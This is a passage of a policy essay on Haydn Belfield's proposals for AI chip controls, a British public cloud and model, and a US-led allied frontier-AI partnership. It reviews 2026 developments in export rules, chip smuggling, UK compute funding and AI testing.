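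The compromise makes sense because location checks reveal far less about a customer than a meter does, and a fault in them cannot shut down a hospital's computers. They also suit export controls, which are meant to keep chips out of certain countries. Belfield's treaty would need more than location checks, because it also has to give inspectors evidence about training.

China objects to the whole approach. In July 2026, when the Senate moved to add this bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Belfield had foreseen such hostility and replied that existing controls cut China off completely, whereas his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

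That reply no longer holds, because in January 2026 the United States opened a licensing route for sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The H200 is one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips, and the United States was still allowing sales case by case in December. Under a treaty that offered chips in return for safeguards, China would now have to accept the safeguards to get chips, some of which it can already buy.

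### How much smuggling there has been

Belfield wrote in 2024 that, according to most assessments, diversion was "relatively small and insignificant". Later evidence suggests otherwise, largely because of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA for chips, some of which may have gone to China. If a quarter of that money bought chips for China, the $3 billion spent would fall within the $1 billion to $10 billion that Belfield expected a GPT-5-generation training cluster to cost.

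*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how Megaspeed got its chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity, and four days after that NVIDIA certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. The sellers needed no licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean.

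Belfield's registry alone would not have stopped this, since it would have recorded ordinary sales to a company in Singapore. Officials would also have had to ask who controlled the buyer and who would use the chips, as a know-your-customer rule requires. NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other NVIDIA customers. The registry would have exposed these later resales by recording the chips' chain of custody. One of the resellers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that the United States has blacklisted.

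*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. He had previously said there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he believes NVIDIA never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He also says that no company can stop smuggling alone, and mentions Fleet Intelligence, a tool NVIDIA has deployed to help detect it. When NVIDIA announced the tool in December 2025, it would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Customers use the tool to monitor their own chips, so a smuggler has little reason to turn it on.

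Huang did not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which McGuire calls the most important question of the hearings. Without that number, nobody can say what share of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips, and that gap is an argument for a registry. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, has so few resources that a crackdown on smuggling is almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

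### The November rule and the bills in Congress

Some Chinese developers can use American chips without smuggling them. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that they use the chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). These countries have in effect served as compute havens, although Belfield used the term for states that avoid safety rules.

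The Commerce Department filed a rule against this practice on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the 30 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, that many chips would take about 14 years to perform a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it just by spreading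 one job across connected sites.

Exporters also need licences for sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers with American headquarters. The department chose these countries because of the risk of diversion, not because they lack rules on frontier AI. The rule also formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licences. The Diffusion Rule was the closest the United States had come to a worldwide system like Belfield's, but the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies, whom he would need for a treaty.

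Congress may go further by adding three chip bills to the defence bill. Scott signalled his support for them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed to add them, and Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The March version of the Chip Security Act, the bill on tracking, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, and let the department choose between location checks, audits and other methods. None of the three was yet law on 5 December, but McGuire expected all of them to pass by the end of the year.

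The remaining bill, the MATCH Act, concerns China's ability to make its own chips. It would stop ASML from selling China any deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which are an older type than its extreme ultraviolet machines. The November rule also restores limits that keep Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. Belfield thought that Chinese self-sufficiency in AI chips was "years if not decades away", and these measures suggest that China still relies on foreign tools and factories.

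A successful Chinese chip industry would threaten Belfield's treaty more than smuggling would. Smugglers depend on chips that members make, and have to keep finding new ones. A Chinese supplier could sell to any state the treaty excluded, and the agency would lose its main sanction. Tighter controls slow that industry by denying it tools, but they also guarantee it customers. Huang's testimony favours the opposite approach, having the world build its AI on American technology. That would keep foreign buyers dependent on chips that members could later withhold, but in the meantime it would give China more of the computing power the controls are meant to deny it.

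## Britain and its allies: public computing and a joint AI project

The chip treaty would determine which states may buy AI chips. Belfield also wants governments to pay for some of the computing. In 2023 he proposed a public cloud and a public AI model for Britain, and in 2024 he described a far larger project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together.

### A British cloud and a British model

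Belfield wrote the 2023 briefing *Great British Cloud and BritGPT* for Labour for the Long Term, a think-tank close to the Labour Party, which was then in opposition. In May that year, the Guardian reported that the think-tank wanted Labour to pledge £11 billion, including £10 billion for a national cloud. BritGPT would be a public model meant to provide goods that markets neglect.

The argument for BritGPT is the usual one for public research. Companies train models for customers who can pay, so they have little reason to work on problems such as rare diseases. A public model for such work would not have to match the best commercial models at everything else, which would keep its cost down.

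A general British rival to the American models is much harder to defend. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that Britain should not try to out-build the United States or China, because money is limited, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular. The institute proposes only enough computing in Britain to run critical services, with any surplus going to universities, start-ups and joint work with other middle-sized powers. It also thinks health service data could support a strong British programme in medical AI, which is close to the original idea of BritGPT.

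Energy would be a particular problem for a national cloud. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) write in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in America, and that some British data centres face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection.

The briefing came out two months after the government's Future of Compute Review. Some of Belfield's Cambridge colleagues, though not Belfield himself, criticised that review for neglecting governance.

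### What Britain has paid for

Labour won the 2024 election, and its plans have been smaller than Belfield's proposals. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits up to £2 billion by 2030, a fifth of what Belfield wanted for the cloud alone. More than £1 billion of it will expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers, and up to £750 million will buy a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

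The roadmap promises to raise the AI Research Resource from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", or billion billion operations a second, by 2030. Such figures usually refer to fast, low-precision arithmetic, at which an H100 can reach about 4,000 trillion operations a second. On that basis, the expanded system would equal about 105,000 H100s. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for training, it could repeat a run of GPT-4's size in about a week and complete one of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 37 days. The run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations that Belfield thought possible by 2030 would take about 200 years. Britain will therefore have enough hardware to train a specialised public model, if other researchers give up their time on the system, but not a frontier one.

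The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (June 2026) concentrates on helping British chip companies. It includes a £750 million supercomputer that combines different types of chip, with £400 million for specialised chips. The government will commit £150 million of that £400 million in advance to new chips for inference, so that their designers have a customer. The Sovereign AI Fund has another £500 million to invest in promising companies, with computing as its priority.

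The plan also mentions a National Cloud Infrastructure Programme worth several billion pounds, which it presents as a way for the government to buy cloud services and for British hardware firms to find customers. The programme sounds like the Great British Cloud, but the resemblance is not evidence that Belfield influenced it, since the United States and the EU had similar public computing schemes. BritGPT has no obvious counterpart in the plan. Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain still has no general-purpose model developer of its own.

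In the hardware plan, Britain promises to advise chip designers on export licences and to fit those licences to their needs, within its security obligations. Belfield's chip treaty would use licences to pressure the buyer's government. Britain has some such leverage through Arm, whose technology is in many of the most advanced AI chips, but the plan treats Arm as an industrial strength and a partner in training engineers.

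### Testing without legal powers

Britain's main achievement in AI governance is the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before release. Earlier in 2026 it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to Cavanaugh and Singer. But developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily. In November the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. They listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or stop a release.

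Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, has so far focused mostly on international agreement. On 30 November he called for four "guardrails": human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is used for good. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His government's Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

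The government has resisted stronger laws. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to submit models for independent testing. He said Britain might lose its access to frontier models if it passed such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). Officials also fear that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

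His worry exposes a weakness in Belfield's domestic scheme for any country but the United States, because the scheme relies on a government's power to deny chips to a company that refuses oversight. Britain has no such power over an American developer, which can instead withhold its models from Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

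Research cited by Smith offers some evidence of how such terms might affect Britain's access to AI models. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU has a frontier AI law and Britain does not, yet the gap between them is only four percentage points, and other rules, such as those on privacy, may explain part of it. The figures do not suggest that a testing law would cut Britain off from new models, but they can't rule out retaliation by Washington.

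The government may also be closer to legislating than Reynolds implied. In October it proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, require tests and punish companies that refused. Smith, who is critical of the clause, says it could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used the developer's model. Parliament had not passed the bill by 30 November.

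The bill would also bring data centres under cybersecurity rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government's summary mentions no know-your-customer rule for cloud companies, so Britain would still lack that part of Belfield's scheme.

### A fighter programme for AI

Belfield's larger proposal is a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI (the Allied Partnership). It would include the United States and democratic allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies involved could include NVIDIA, ASML and TSMC from the chip supply chain, the large cloud providers, and OpenAI and Anthropic.

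People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield accepts part of the comparison. European countries founded CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and small states, and he expected AI clusters to become too expensive for them too. But CERN has little military value and has included geopolitical rivals. He considers a joint AI project with China neither feasible nor desirable because frontier AI matters so much to national security.

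His preferred model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The United States led it, Lockheed Martin was the main contractor, and allies joined in three tiers. A country's tier depended on how much it paid and determined how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and how soon it got aircraft.

Belfield puts the F-35's initial research and development cost at $400 billion, about the same as a cluster for a run of 10<sup>29</sup> operations. But $400 billion was roughly the cost of developing and buying the whole American fleet. The US Government Accountability Office put development alone at about $55 billion after the programme was restructured in 2012. The F-35 is therefore a precedent for shared development at about a seventh of the scale he had in mind. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

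### From a pilot to a near-monopoly

The partnership would begin by agreeing on money, partners and a site. Companies would already have bought the current generation of chips, so the governments would commit in advance to buy the next one. In the second phase, the partnership would build a cluster in the United States, under American security, and train a frontier model, with thorough tests before, during and after training.

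Users in member states could then reach the model over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. The licensees would need monitoring, because someone could copy the weights or retrain the model for dangerous uses. He suggests that the International AI Agency could do the monitoring.

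If the pilot worked, the members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster, much as CERN's members approved one accelerator after another. They would not have to make a huge commitment at the start.

In the fourth and most radical phase, private and national projects would join the partnership because chipmakers would sell the partnership the newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively. Other developers could buy those chips only when the partnership moved on to the next generation, so they would always be a generation behind. They could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models.

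In the last phase, the partnership would negotiate with rivals such as China. A joint project has to tell its own members when a training run will start, how long it will last and how much compute it will use, and it could share some of this information with Beijing. Belfield also thinks a surprise attack would be harder to prepare in secret if several allies and companies had to agree to it. But China would still be outside the project and without the best chips, and he expects it to object, as it does to export controls.

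### Private, national or allied

Belfield argues for comparing the partnership with the realistic alternatives, which he takes to be projects run by large companies or by one government. He ranks the three options on seven criteria, with 1 as the best.

| | Allied | Private | National |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Secure against theft | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Safe | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Non-adversarial (no harmful race) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
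| Peaceful | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard to misuse | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Feasible | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The allied project comes first on five criteria, but the table overstates its advantage. Avoiding a race and avoiding a war are closely related, and Belfield ranks the three projects identically on both. Feasibility also differs from the other criteria, because a project that never starts can't provide safety or peace. The rankings are also only Belfield's judgements.

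Several of the rankings depend on a large lead. Belfield reasons that an allied project would control nearly all the best chips and much of the talent, so it could spend more time on safety. A purely American project would have a smaller lead if America's allies withheld their resources.

### What Britain would bring, and who would decide

Each ally would contribute something the United States needs. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each have part of the chip supply chain, while France, Canada and Scandinavia have plentiful cheap electricity. Britain and Canada would bring AI researchers and a long history of sharing intelligence with Washington. Britain could now also offer the AI Security Institute's testing experience. Britain's expensive electricity would matter less than it does for a national cloud, because the cluster would be in America.

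Security concerns could hinder Britain's main contribution. Belfield notes that many government facilities admit only citizens, and that staff may have to accept intrusive vetting, give up their own devices and work in windowless rooms. If the partnership applied the same citizenship rule, it would need an exemption for the foreign researchers it was supposed to recruit. American officials would also remember Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and British citizen who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

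Belfield considers having members decide unanimously, by majority vote, or by votes weighted according to their contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects the United States to reject all of these options because they risk deadlock or its being outvoted. The American government would probably make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its partners.

Allies could negotiate terms before joining, complain later and, as a last resort, leave. They would have some influence at the start, when the project needs their money and chips, but less once the cluster is running, because an ally that leaves can't take the computers and can keep the model only if it already has a copy. The Manhattan Project is a bad precedent. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after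 the war.

The allies' other option is a project without the United States. Belfield cites a proposal for the EU to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could be combined with Asian chips and British and Canadian talent. He calls this option very much a second-best, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China.

### Could companies pay for it themselves?

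Belfield's first argument to Washington is that allies would share the cost. In 2024 he expected each generation's computing cluster to cost about ten times as much as the last. He estimated $1 billion to $10 billion for GPT-5 and $100 billion to $1 trillion for GPT-7, which he tentatively dated to 2030. He thought the largest companies might just be able to afford the GPT-7 cluster by "betting the company", but that a cluster costing more than $1 trillion would probably need a state to fund it.

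Companies have since spent money faster than that reasoning allowed for. Figures that Fortune published in October 2026 for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to as much as $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion. Belfield noted that some of the world's biggest companies, such as TSMC and Exxon, invested $20 billion to $30 billion a year. The $740 billion is spread over many sites and isn't all for AI, so it isn't the price of one cluster, but it does show that companies can raise such sums without a treaty.

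He was right that the bills would become enormous, but they have not yet led companies to ask governments to share them. Public money also looks small beside private spending. The €100 billion European proposal comes to at most €20 billion a year, around a tenth of Amazon's plan. The four companies spend the equivalent of Britain's £2 billion programme in less than two days. The argument would be stronger if investors lost patience, since governments might then be the only ones willing to pay for the next cluster. For now, allies can offer the United States their factories and skills rather than money.

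### Does Washington want its allies inside?

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to chips. Britain, Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration. The coalition supports Belfield's claim that the United States needs its allies' resources, but it also shows that the United States can seek their cooperation on supplies without training models with them or giving them a share in the result.

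Access to the models has been less secure. According to Chatham House, in 2026 the White House, apparently acting on its own authority, temporarily restricted access to two of the newest American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Chatham House adds that the Tech Prosperity Deal, under which Britain had announced £150 billion of future investment, was reportedly on hold by July. The AI Security Institute's early access to Mythos shows that a trusted ally can still get privileged treatment, but the Allied Partnership would leave the White House with the power to restrict access on its own.

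Allies can draw opposite conclusions from this. The policy researcher Anton Leicht thinks they should join a US-led supply chain, with each country doing what it does best. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he expects freely available models, now about four months behind the frontier, to fall further behind as the leading companies restrict access, which would make waiting for free copies a poor strategy. He also warns that European countries could grow richer from AI and still lose the ability to resist American demands over land, resources or military bases. Chatham House instead wants Britain to pool its efforts with other middle-sized powers while keeping its ties to Washington.

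Belfield's plan is closer to Leicht's, and it makes the most sense for allies who bargain early, while the United States still depends on their factories. They would need written guarantees of access to the models, because a right to be consulted would not have prevented the 2026 limits.

### One project instead of four

Belfield acknowledges that the partnership would concentrate power. If it absorbed the private developers, the number of Western frontier projects might fall from about four to one. He lists likely drawbacks, including less freedom for companies to experiment, fewer approaches, more bureaucracy, and a risk that whoever controlled the project would misuse it. One poor choice about how to train models could affect every advanced model in the alliance.

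Belfield replies that rising costs have already concentrated frontier AI in four or five companies, and that a project answerable to several democracies is better than one answerable to shareholders or a single government. He also wants strong oversight from Congress and the courts.

The first part of the reply understates the difference between four projects and one. Four companies can compete for staff and customers, and a researcher who thinks one is reckless can move to another. Under the partnership, anyone who wanted to work on frontier AI would have only one possible employer, backed by the government that controlled the supply of chips. The oversight he proposes is also entirely American. British voters would help to pay for the project, but neither Congress nor the American courts answer to them. Parliament could question British ministers about American decisions, but its only sanction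 would be to withdraw Britain from the project.
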